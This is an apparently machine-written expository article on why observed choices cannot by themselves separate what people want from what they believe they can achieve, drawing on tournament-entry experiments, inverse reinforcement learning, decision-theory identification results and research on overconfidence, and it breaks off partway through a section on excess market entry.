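# Separating what people want from what they believe they can achieve when inferring preferences from behaviour

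## How wants and ability beliefs combine in a choice

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to a new tax or pay scheme. AI researchers use it to let a machine learn a goal from human behaviour when nobody can write the goal down. Both groups face the same difficulty, because what a person does depends on both what they want and what they think they can achieve, and an observer sees neither. A student who does not apply to a selective university may not want to go there, or she may want to go badly but think she has no chance of getting in.

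A person's *preference* is how they rank outcomes, regardless of their chance of achieving them. Economists represent it with a utility function, and machine-learning researchers with a reward function. An *ability belief* is the person's estimate of what their actions will achieve, such as their subjective chance of success. *Actual ability* is what their actions would in fact achieve, such as their true chance of success. A person is overconfident when their ability belief is higher than their actual ability.

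In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, preference and ability belief combine by multiplication:

value of trying = p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure)

Here U is the person's utility and p is the chance of success they believe they have. They try if this value is higher than the value of the alternative. Their actual ability determines how the attempt turns out, and experience may gradually make p more accurate, but only the belief affects the choice itself. Because U and p are multiplied, the choice is hard for an observer to interpret. A small chance of something the person wants a lot can have exactly the same value as a large chance of something they want less.

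### Two people who refuse the same tournament

Experimental economists have studied a simple version of this problem in the laboratory. Niederle and Vesterlund (2006), in *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?*, had people add up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes and then choose how to be paid for the next round. They could take a piece rate, which paid a fixed sum per correct answer, or enter a four-person tournament in which the top scorer earned four times the piece rate and the rest earned nothing. Van Veldhuizen (2017), in *Gender Differences in Tournament Choices*, repeated the design in Berlin, paying 0.50 euros per problem under the piece rate or 2 euros per problem to the tournament winner. A later section covers the findings of such experiments.

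Take someone who expects to solve 10 problems. The piece rate brings 5 euros for certain, and the tournament brings 20 euros or nothing. With x for the number of problems, van Veldhuizen's rule is to enter if

p × U(2x) > U(0.5x)

A risk-neutral person values a gamble at its average payout, so U is the money itself and the rule becomes 20p > 5. They enter if they believe their chance of winning is above 25%. The number of problems cancels out, so the threshold is the same for fast and slow adders. Someone with no idea how they compare with three strangers would also put their chance of winning at 25%.

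Money is not everything, though. Niederle and Vesterlund allow for a "psychic cost" of performing against others, or a psychic benefit for people who enjoy it. Chen, Dutz and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Willingness-to-Pay to Decompose Beliefs and Preferences that Determine Selection into Competition*, write the value of a pay scheme as the believed chance of winning, times the expected score, times the pay per problem, plus a term for everything non-monetary. (Strictly, the score that belongs in the formula is the one the person expects *if they win*, which may be higher than their average. The example keeps it at 10.)

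Suppose two risk-neutral people, Ruth and Peter, both turn the tournament down, and each would in fact win 40% of the time. Ruth doesn't mind competing but puts her chance of winning at 20%. Peter puts his at 40% but dislikes competing. At 40%, his expected payout from the tournament is 8 euros, 3 more than the piece rate. Any distaste equivalent to losing more than 3 euros would therefore keep him out, and his is equivalent to losing 4.

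| | Ruth | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of winning | 20% | 40% |
| Expected winnings | 4 euros | 8 euros |
| Distaste for competing | none | 4 euros |
| Value of entering | 4 euros | 4 euros |
| Value of the piece rate | 5 euros | 5 euros |
| Choice | refuses | refuses |
| Value of entering once told the true chance is 40% | 8 euros | 4 euros |
| Choice once told | enters | refuses |

An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell Ruth and Peter apart. Accurate feedback about their chances would lead Ruth to enter, because she refused on a mistaken belief, but it would not change Peter's choice, because he already had his chances right. If Ruth's true chance had been 20%, feedback would not have led her to enter either, because the piece rate is the better deal at those odds. So if someone still refuses after accurate feedback, that does not by itself prove a distaste for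 competing.

The example simplifies real choices in a few ways. Risk aversion can lead someone to refuse to compete, just as a dislike of competing or doubt about winning can. If a person's utility is the square root of the money, they must believe they have at least a 50% chance of winning before they would give up a sure 5 euros for a chance at 20 or nothing, so someone who puts their chance at 40% and rather likes competing may still refuse. Beliefs about winning also depend on how people judge their rivals as well as themselves, and Ruth might judge her own speed accurately but think the others are faster. Niederle and Vesterlund removed part of this guesswork by scoring entrants against the other group members' earlier results, so nobody had to predict who else would enter.

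The taste term can also contain the belief. Chen and colleagues' model includes a dislike of learning that one has lost, and the expected size of that dislike depends on how likely a person thinks losing is. If Peter minds only losing, a dislike worth a little over 5 euros per loss is enough to keep him out, since he expects to lose 60% of the time. Good news about his chances would then both raise his expected winnings and reduce the distaste he expects to feel. How cleanly wants separate from beliefs therefore depends partly on how the model is written.

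The ambiguity also arises outside tournaments. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) makes the general point that observed choices may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations. The next section gives a proof of this in a formal setting.

### When one choice leads to another

Most behaviour worth learning from is not a single yes or no. Suppose the tournament is a week away and Ruth can spend each evening practising or resting. To describe such a situation, economists and AI researchers both use a *Markov decision process*, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat as the common framework of the two fields. It has a set of states (how fast Ruth can add, how many days remain), a set of actions (practise, rest, enter, decline), a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks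 rewards the later they arrive, and dynamics, the rule giving the probability of each next state after each action. The value of action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, T the dynamics and V(s′) the value of being in state s′ and choosing well from there on. The sum runs over every state that might come next. In words: what the action brings now, plus the discounted average of what it leads to. This is the tournament rule again, with T in the role of the chance of winning.

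*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator, and looks for the reward function that best explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds good behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likens the method to revealed preference in economics, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

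People do not always take the best action, so the method needs some allowance for error. The usual one is the *noisily rational model*, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but none is certain:

probability of a in s ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reach the same formula by assuming that the person always picks the best option, but that passing influences on taste, which the observer cannot see, make the choices look random. With β at 1 per euro, Ruth and Peter each enter the tournament 27% of the time, because entering is worth 1 euro less to each of them than declining. Their rates would also match at any other β, so watching each of them make a hundred choices would not tell them apart, provided that neither learns anything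 along the way.

In this framework, the reward r represents Ruth's preferences. The true dynamics T represent her actual ability, by determining how much faster an evening's practice makes her and how often she then wins. A second set of dynamics represents her beliefs about her ability. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) calls this second set the *internal dynamics*, meaning the demonstrator's own, possibly false, model of what their actions bring about. The paper's central observation is that behaviour can be poor in the real world yet close to optimal under the internal dynamics. For example, resting every evening is sensible if Ruth thinks practice is useless for someone like her.

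Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses the true T where the believed one should go. Structural econometrics often does the same by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's subjective probabilities match the actual ones. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If we apply it to Ruth, only the reward can explain her restful week, so we would infer that she does not much care about winning. Reddy and colleagues showed in simulation that the standard method does learn wrong rewards from demonstrators who have mistaken beliefs about the dynamics.

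### Other errors that look like a false ability belief

A person can fail to pursue what they want for reasons unrelated to how they judge their own abilities. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) usefully sorts such errors by the part of the value calculation each one disturbs.

Slips disturb the final step, where the person takes the best action. For example, Peter means to click "piece rate" but clicks "tournament". The noisily rational formula was designed for such errors. Slips don't consistently favour one option, except that worse slips are rarer, whereas false ability beliefs shift choices in the same direction every time. One could still treat these beliefs as extra noise by fitting β to the person, an approach that *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested on simulated people. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards when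 the simulated person was short-sighted, but not when the person was over-optimistic about good outcomes.

Limited planning makes people ignore or underweight later payoffs. Someone who considers only tomorrow will rest tonight, even if they know that practice works and want very much to win, because the payoff comes after tomorrow. Chan and colleagues model this either by lowering the discount factor or by stopping the calculation after a fixed number of steps.

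Mistaken ability beliefs are errors about what follows from an action, so they alter the dynamics. Chan and colleagues give two formulas for such errors. For optimism and pessimism, they multiply each outcome's true probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. A mildly pessimistic ω of −0.05 per euro turns a true 40% chance of winning 20 euros into a believed chance of just under 20%, which almost exactly matches Ruth's belief. The size of the mistake depends on the stakes, so in this formula the belief already depends partly on what the person wants. For the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over random events, they raise each true probability to a power n and rescale. With n = 2, a 40% chance of winning becomes 31%, which is odd for an illusion of control. The chance falls because the formula exaggerates whichever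 outcome is likelier, here losing. It represents a person who thinks the world is more predictable than it is, which is not quite the same as a person who thinks too well of themselves.

False beliefs about the world differ from false beliefs about one's own ability. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers someone who takes a roundabout route across a small map of restaurants. One explanation is that they want noodles and don't know that the noodle shop has closed. They are mistaken about the state of the world, not about what they can do. In the tournament, the counterpart would be someone who refuses to enter because they misread the prize as 1 euro per problem. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a modeller could treat a person's unknown skill as one more hidden fact about the state. It still matters in practice,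 because a sign on the door can correct everyone's belief about the shop, while correcting an ability belief takes information about the particular person.

Observers can also be wrong about what a person can actually do. In an essay first posted in 2017, Steinhardt and Evans point out that if we wrongly assume someone can take an action, we may conclude that they place a high value on not taking it.

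### Why a helper needs the distinction

The difference between Ruth and Peter matters little for predicting their next choice under unchanged conditions, since both will refuse again, but it matters for a system that is supposed to help them. AI researchers often describe that task as an assistance game, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines as a human and a robot acting in a shared environment to achieve an objective that only the human knows at the start. Suppose the helper sees Ruth refuse and assumes she knows her true 40% chance. It can then explain her refusal only by a distaste for competing of more than 3 euros, and it will stop showing her tournaments to respect that distaste. This withholds something she wants but thought was out of reach. If the helper makes the reverse error and concludes that Peter merely lacks confidence, it will keep pressing him to enter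 contests he dislikes.

The problem remains even when the ability belief is accurate, because help changes what is achievable. If Ruth's true chance had been 20%, she would have been right to refuse to enter on her own, but she would want to enter with coaching that raised it to 40%. Her past choices reflect what she thought was worth attempting without help, while a helper needs to know how she ranks the outcomes themselves.

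Requests have a similar weakness, since people ask for what they believe the system can deliver. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes people choosing a robot's reward function based on their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about what the robot can do. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) built planning problems in which a simulated user held false beliefs about the system and left some goals unstated, then asked language models to name everything the user wanted. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model tested, identified 44% to 75% of the unstated goals with the better of two prompts, depending on the kind of problem. None of the models asked the user a question first, though the prompts had not invited them to.

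## Why choices alone cannot separate the two

Suppose failure is worth nothing to someone, so the value of trying is p × U, the believed chance of success times the worth of success. An observer offers her different sure payments in place of the attempt and finds that she switches at 4 euros. The observer then knows that p × U is 4. This fits a 20% chance at something worth 20 euros, a 40% chance at something worth 10, or an 80% chance at something worth 5. If we multiply the chance by any number and divide the worth by the same number, every choice between trying and a sure payment stays the same. More data of this kind would only help the observer estimate the product more precisely.

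Trying for something is decent evidence of wanting it. If a person pays 4 euros to make an attempt, and doesn't enjoy the attempt for its own sake, she must value success at 4 euros or more, because the chance she assigns to it can't exceed 100%. Not trying is only weak evidence of not wanting something, because it puts no upper limit on how much a person values success. Someone who won't pay even a cent to try may want success enormously but think it almost impossible.

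Caplin (2016), in *Economic Data Engineering*, credits the economists Block and Marschak with first pointing out this problem in 1960. They worried that a person might pick an item from a menu either because she likes it best or because she failed to notice a better one. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that the problem remains in a more general model, in which utility may also depend on how the options not taken would have turned out. Any two combinations of utility and probability with the same product still fit the same choices.

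### Manski's two examples

Manski illustrates the point with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that proposers value fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Each is either selfish, caring only about their own payoff, or fair, caring equally about both players' payoffs, and holds one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept.

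| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to half | a quarter | half |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to half | half | half |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to everything | half | two thirds |

Four of the six types offer half. Two of those four are selfish and simply expect the other player to turn down less.

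Manski (1991), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, models young people who stay in school if the income they expect to gain from it, plus their taste for school, is greater than zero. The true gain rises with ability, but suppose the young people don't know this and all expect the average income of those who went before them. Their ability then has no effect on the gain they expect. An economist who assumes they do know will notice that the larger gains available to able students don't seem to attract them, and may wrongly conclude that young people don't care about the returns to schooling, when in fact they care but misjudge their own gain.

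Experience does not necessarily correct such a belief. If abler people also like school more, those who enrol are abler than average, and in equilibrium their average earnings equal what everyone expected. This happens in each generation, even though a typical young person who enrolled would earn less than expected.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations. Manski objects that adolescents would then have to know something economists had tried to measure for thirty years, in perhaps hundreds of studies, without agreeing on how. He would rather ask people how likely they think different outcomes are, as a later section describes.

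### What bets reveal

Offering a cash prize seems to solve the problem, because the observer then knows what winning is worth. If winning the tournament pays Ruth 20 euros and she would swap her entry for a sure 4 euros, she must put her chance at 20%. Leonard Savage proved a general version of this idea in 1954. If a person's choices among bets obey his axioms, they fit only one utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and only one set of probabilities to go with it.

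Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, traces that uniqueness to a convention. Savage's theorem treats a payment of the same amount in every state of the world as having the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this, and no choice could refute it. Without the convention, the scaling argument returns. Give each state s a positive number k(s), and let E(k) be the average of these numbers, weighted by the original probabilities π(s). Then set

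new probability of s = π(s) × k(s) / E(k)

new utility of x in s = u(x) / k(s)

The expected utility of every bet is now its old value divided by E(k), so the ranking of bets stays the same.

For Ruth, the two states are that her score wins or that it loses. In one account, she puts her chance of winning at 20% and values a euro equally in both states. In another, she puts her chance at 40% but values a euro only three eighths as much if she wins as if she loses, perhaps because she would need a treat more after losing. A bet that pays *a* euros if she wins and *b* if she loses is worth 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* to her in the first account and 0.15*a* + 0.6*b* in the second. The second value is always three quarters of the first, so she would rank bets on her own result the same way in both accounts, and her choices among them can't show which account is right.

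Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through a standard example of such *state-dependent utility*. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome to learn what he thinks of her chances. If her death would make him more cautious with money, or make him shun it, his bets violate one of Savage's axioms, which gives the theorist some warning. With other reactions, his bets satisfy every axiom and the theorist gets no warning. Suppose he thinks the chances are even but would enjoy each euro half as much if she died. Savage's method then puts his belief in her survival at two thirds. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the method represents him as certain that she will live.

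Whether a person succeeds at a task can easily affect how much she values money. If failing would make her too miserable to enjoy money, she will bet on her own success as though she were more confident than she is. An observer who took her bets at face value would conclude that she was overconfident.

### When the bettor can influence the result

The usual reading of Savage's theorem also requires that the person cannot affect which state comes about. Bets on one's own success violate this condition because people try harder when they have more at stake, and a large enough bet on failure would pay them to fail. Economists call this *moral hazard*.

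The economist Jacques Drèze saw that it could help the observer. In his model, the person can bring about a range of probabilities through efforts that nobody else sees, and she values each bet at the best she could make of it:

value of a bet = the highest expected utility that any available effort would give it

Suppose Ruth believes that she would win 40% of the time with practice and 20% without. If only winning pays, she practises. As the payment for losing rises, she reaches a point where she would be just as glad to lose as to win, and beyond it she stops practising. The observer doesn't see whether she practises, but does see that her bets give more weight to losing once she stops. By finding many such turning points, the observer learns how many extra euros after a loss make up for an extra euro after a win. Ordinary bets don't determine this exchange rate, but once the observer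 knows it, they can work out both the 40% and the 20% from her other bets.

Drèze and Karni both concluded that influence solves the identification problem. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, disagrees. He argues that the person must be able to vary the probabilities in enough independent ways, which influence over every state doesn't guarantee. In his counterexample, the person can shift the probability of each of three states, but the first and third always stay equally likely. Her bets are equally consistent with a belief that the third is always three times as likely as the first. Baccelli also objects that the method only recovers what she believes will happen given one effort or another, which mixes her view of the event with her view of her own influence. This is a drawback for someone who wants an expert's opinion about the event,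 but it matters much less here, because an ability belief is a belief about what one's efforts will achieve.

A more serious difficulty in applying Drèze's model to ability is that it treats all efforts as equally pleasant. If practice bores Ruth, she will give it up even though she would still rather win, and the observer will underestimate how much she wants to win. Karni allows some efforts to be less pleasant than others, but his observer has to see the efforts. In one of his examples, a person gets a cholesterol result, takes up a diet (the effort) and buys health insurance (the bet). His key assumption is that, for a given outcome, how strongly the person prefers one payment to another doesn't depend on the effort she made or the information she received. This would fail for a runner who enjoys prize money more after a hard season of training.

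Drèze and Rustichini conclude in their survey of the field that choices do not identify probabilities when people have no influence over what happens. They suggest turning to hypothetical preferences, such as what someone would choose if the odds were a stated number.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

So far we have assumed that the person maximises expected utility given her own beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption and ask what an observer could learn about someone without knowing how rational she is.

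They give the observer every advantage. The observer knows the environment perfectly and also knows the person's *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible state. The task is to split the policy into a reward function R and a *planner* D, a rule that takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including her biases and false beliefs. A pair fits the behaviour if

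D(R) = the observed policy

By the theorem, any reward function can be paired with some planner to produce the observed policy. The proof uses a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. This is dangerous for a machine that acts on its best guess. Whatever it does, under some reward function its result will fall short of the best possible by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

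A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and the normal response to a contrived explanation is to prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Then they construct three degenerate explanations, which for Ruth would be:

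- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
- In every situation she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always takes the most immediately rewarding action.
- In every situation she hates doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the most immediately unpleasant action.

Each of the three absurd explanations can be written as a program for her policy plus a few extra lines. Any explanation that fits must also generate her policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy's own program. The three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A fourth explanation, about as simple as the true one, reverses both the true planner and the true reward. It says that she wants the opposite of what she really wants and acts against those supposed wants. The two reversals cancel out, so it generates the same policy.

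The true explanation is probably longer than the three degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They give arguments that the true explanation is longer, but present this as a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Their results hold for languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, in a few lines.

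### How much of this applies to ability beliefs

The theorem is so strong because the planner can be anything. A person with a false belief about her abilities is a much more limited case, because she still picks what she thinks is best and is wrong only about what her actions will achieve. Assuming this rules out some of the absurd explanations. She can't be someone who always seeks the worst. She also can't want nothing, at least under the noisily rational model, since she would then choose at random.

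Other absurd explanations fit the same choices. If beliefs can be wrong in any way, a person who practises every evening might want to lose and think that practice will slow her down. If actions can be rewarding in themselves, she might simply want to do each thing she does, whatever she believes about the results. To rule out these explanations, we have to assume that she cares about results and is right about the direction in which her actions affect them.

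Even then, the scaling problem remains. The observer knows that she would like to win and that she thinks practice helps, but not how much she wants to win or how much she thinks practice helps. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier than he did, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The second explanation sounds silly only because we already know that people tend to underestimate how long things take. The noisily rational model does not include this knowledge, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

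Asking the student doesn't get around the theorem either, because giving an answer is also an action. His answer is evidence of what he believed only if we assume that he is sincere and aware of his own beliefs.

### Assumptions that restore identification

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and propose building a minimal set of them into machines.

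One possible assumption is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because someone who always gets the most of what she wants behaves, in every task, just like someone who wants the opposite and always gets the least of it. They therefore add one of two further assumptions, either that the observer already knows the person's goal in some tasks, which a later section discusses, or that the person is close to optimal. Assuming near-optimality rules out the reversed explanation, but it also treats an accurate belief about ability as more plausible than a mistaken one. An observer who assumes it will therefore make the same mistake about Ruth as a helper that assumes she knows her true chance.

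Another approach is to watch the same person under different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent proofs that an expert's demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity in the reward, and contributes algorithms for choosing which dynamics to test. But an expert, in this sense, responds correctly to each change. Suppose coaching raises Ruth's true chance from 40% to 60%, but she doesn't believe in it and still refuses to compete. Her expected winnings are now 12 euros, against 5 for the piece rate, so an observer who treats her as an expert will infer a distaste for competing worth more than 7 euros. The more the coaching helps, the larger this error becomes. Changing the dynamics therefore separates wants from beliefs only if the observer knows how the change affects the person's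 beliefs.

Economists who study sequences of choices also cannot separate a person's patience from their current payoffs without extra restrictions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) attributes this result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), like most work in this field, assumes that people have rational expectations, so it treats the observed transitions between states as what people expect.

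An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, do without that assumption and still recover both beliefs and preferences. Their method relies on the passage of time. In the example of Ruth's evenings before the tournament, the odds that she practises on evening t satisfy

log odds = [u(practise) − u(rest)] + γ × Σ [S(s′ | practise) − S(s′ | rest)] × V(s′, t+1)

Here u is how pleasant each activity is, γ is the discount factor, S is her believed dynamics and V is the value she places on having speed s′ the next evening. However boring practice is, it is equally boring every evening, so subtracting one evening's log odds from the next evening's cancels the boredom. This leaves the change in V, weighted by what she thinks practice does. V also changes from evening to evening by a rule that contains her beliefs, so with enough evenings the observer can eliminate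 V and solve for the beliefs. With J possible speeds, this takes 2J evenings in a row, or six if there are three speeds. It also takes many people who share Ruth's beliefs, because the formula uses probabilities of practising, and one person's evening shows only whether that person practised.

The scaling argument fails here because of what An and colleagues assume about randomness. The passing influences on taste that make choices look random follow a known distribution, which is the same in every state. This gives utility a fixed unit, since the observer can tell how much is at stake in a state from how consistently people choose there. It does the job that the constant utility of a payment does for Savage. The method has other requirements too:

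- The discount factor is known.
- Tastes and beliefs stay the same over time.
- Choice probabilities change enough from period to period, and the two actions differ enough in their believed effects.
- For at least one action in one state, the observer already knows what people believe.

An and colleagues set the utility of one action to zero in every state so that they can recover preferences as well. This convention is much like the one Karni criticised in Savage's work.

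Ability beliefs fit some of these requirements badly. People learn about their ability by trying, so their beliefs are unlikely to stay fixed through a week of practice. The known belief is also hard to find. An and colleagues cite a survey as evidence that such beliefs exist, in which people's expectations of survival matched actuarial tables at age 68. Because that evidence came from asking people, the method may still rely partly on survey data.

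The method is also limited to beliefs about moving between states in which people go on making choices, because those later choices show what the states are worth to them. How Ruth spends her evenings could show whether she skips practice because it bores her or because she thinks it useless. But her decision to enter the tournament would still depend only on the product of her confidence and her desire to win, and nothing she does afterwards shows what winning was worth to her, so the method couldn't separate the two.

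An and colleagues applied the method to American survey data on women's decisions to work and found that women in low-income households were too optimistic about their household income rising. With accurate expectations, women with low and medium household incomes would have been more likely to work, and women with high household incomes less likely.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) extends this line of work to people who decide how much attention to pay before they choose. In the simplest version, where people have no hidden differences in taste, an observer can infer part of the utility function from choices even if people start with false beliefs that the observer doesn't know. Without some knowledge of those starting beliefs, the observer can recover only certain features of the rest of the function. An observer who knows the whole utility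 function can also infer the starting beliefs, even false ones, from choices.

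## How accurately people judge their own ability

People misjudge their own ability in regular ways, but no single correction fits all of these errors. If an observer cannot infer people's beliefs about their ability from their choices, this limits how well psychological research on self-assessment can fill the gap. If people reliably overrated their chances of success by a fifth, for example, the observer could raise every true chance by a fifth and attribute the rest of the behaviour to preference.

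### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using one word for three different errors.

- *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three.
- *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high among others. She thinks she came top when half the class beat her.
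- *Overprecision* is being too sure. When people give a range that they are 90% certain contains the length of the Nile, or some similar quantity, the range contains the true figure less than half the time.

Whether overestimation or overplacement matters depends on how an option pays. Overestimating her own score makes the piece rate look better to Ruth than it is, and overestimating her rank does the same for the tournament.

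Overprecision pushes a contestant's believed chance of winning further from 50%, in the direction she already leans. Suppose she expects to finish one problem behind her best rival, and the true margin varies around that forecast with a standard deviation of two problems. Her chance of winning is then about 31%. If she thinks the standard deviation is only one problem, she will put her chance at 16%. In a contest she expected to win, the same overprecision would make her look bold, though her tastes hadn't changed.

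### Why hard and easy tasks produce opposite errors

On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores the most but also rank themselves too low relative to others. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which students faced a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. On average, they gave themselves a 6% chance of beating a fellow student, who presumably knew just as little about the subject.

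Easy tasks have the opposite effect. A 1981 study found that most drivers consider themselves safer and more skilful than the typical driver, and Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) replicated it in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*. In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, a preregistered replication by Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), 756 American online workers again rated themselves above average at easy abilities and below average at difficult ones.

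Moore and Healy explain both errors with one idea. After a quiz, people have only a rough sense of how they did, and an even rougher sense of how others did. A sensible person combines this evidence with what she expected beforehand, and relies more on her expectation where the evidence is weaker.

In their model, a score is the sum of the quiz's easiness, S, which is the same for everyone, and a personal part, L, which is the person's skill or luck. Ruth's gut feeling about her score, y, is her true score plus a random error, E. Write m for the average score she expected before the quiz, and v for the variance of each part. By Bayes' rule, her estimates are

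own score = w × m + (1 − w) × y, with w = v(E) / [v(S) + v(L) + v(E)]

another person's score = w′ × m + (1 − w′) × y, with w′ = [v(L) + v(E)] / [v(S) + v(L) + v(E)]

The weight w′ is larger than w because her gut feeling tells her about other people only through the easiness of the quiz. (The paper prints the second weight in its formula for a person's own score. The first follows from the model's assumptions, and drops to zero, as it should, when she knows her score exactly.)

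Suppose Ruth expected 5 out of 10, and the variances of S, L and E are 6, 2 and 2. Then w is 0.2 and w′ is 0.4. The quiz is hard, everyone scores 1, and her gut feeling is correct. She estimates her own score at 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 and another person's at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, so she overestimates her own score but thinks she did worse than the other person. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, she estimates 8.2 for herself and 7.4 for the other person, so she underestimates her own score but thinks she did better.

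Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and paid them for predicting scores accurately. Before seeing a quiz, the students expected an average score of 5.36, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quiz | Actual score | Believed score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
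| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

The overplacement column shows the lead students thought they had over the other participant, minus their actual lead. The students were also overprecise on quizzes of every difficulty. Ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the true score 73% of the time. Moore and Healy acknowledge that the model doesn't explain this third error.

The first two errors can occur without vanity or faulty reasoning. If Ruth's prior expectations are right, her estimates will be right on average across many quizzes. But when one quiz is harder than people expected, nearly everyone who takes it makes the same mistake. The assumption of rational expectations can therefore hold across all the tasks a person meets and still fail in data from a single task.

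The direction of the error also matters for inferring preferences. If the addition test is unexpectedly hard, Ruth will underrate her chance of winning and may refuse the tournament for that reason. An observer who has read that people are overconfident will overestimate how likely she thinks she is to win, and so overestimate her distaste for competing.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

People may also misjudge their ability in predictable ways depending on how skilled they are. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested students on humour, grammar and logic. The lowest-scoring quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge they need to notice this. For example, judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical sentence.

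Krueger and Mueller (2002) objected that two ordinary effects would produce much of this pattern. One is people's general tendency to think they are better than average. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, will overestimate themselves by about 53 points on average, while the top quarter, at about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by only about 23. The graph will look as though the unskilled have less insight into their ability than the skilled, although nobody's guess in this example depends on their ability.

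The other effect is regression to the mean. A test score depends partly on luck, and people in the bottom quarter had more bad luck than most. Their ability is therefore somewhat better than their score, and a self-assessment based on years of experience will tend to be higher than the score too. In that case, part of the measured error comes from the test rather than the person's belief.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found that on difficult tasks the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst. This is consistent with the better-than-average account, because if everyone guesses the 35th percentile on a hard task, the top quarter is off by 53 points and the bottom quarter by 23. Strong and weak performers may still differ in insight, however. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) fitted models of rational self-assessment to large online experiments on grammar and logic,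 and the data better supported a model in which weak performers are worse at telling whether their answers are right.

An observer shouldn't assume that a weak performer overestimates their own ability, because much of the apparent overestimation depends on how hard the task is and how reliable the test is.

### Overconfidence and excess entry

Economists became interested in these errors partly because many new businesses fail. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, built a laboratory version of the problem. In groups of 12 to 16, participants repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that had room for two, four, six or eight firms. Entrants ranked within the capacity shared $50, with more going to higher ranks. Every other entrant lost $10. With room for four, the entrants as a group therefore made

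$50 − $10 × (number of entrants − 4)

This falls to zero when nine people enter.

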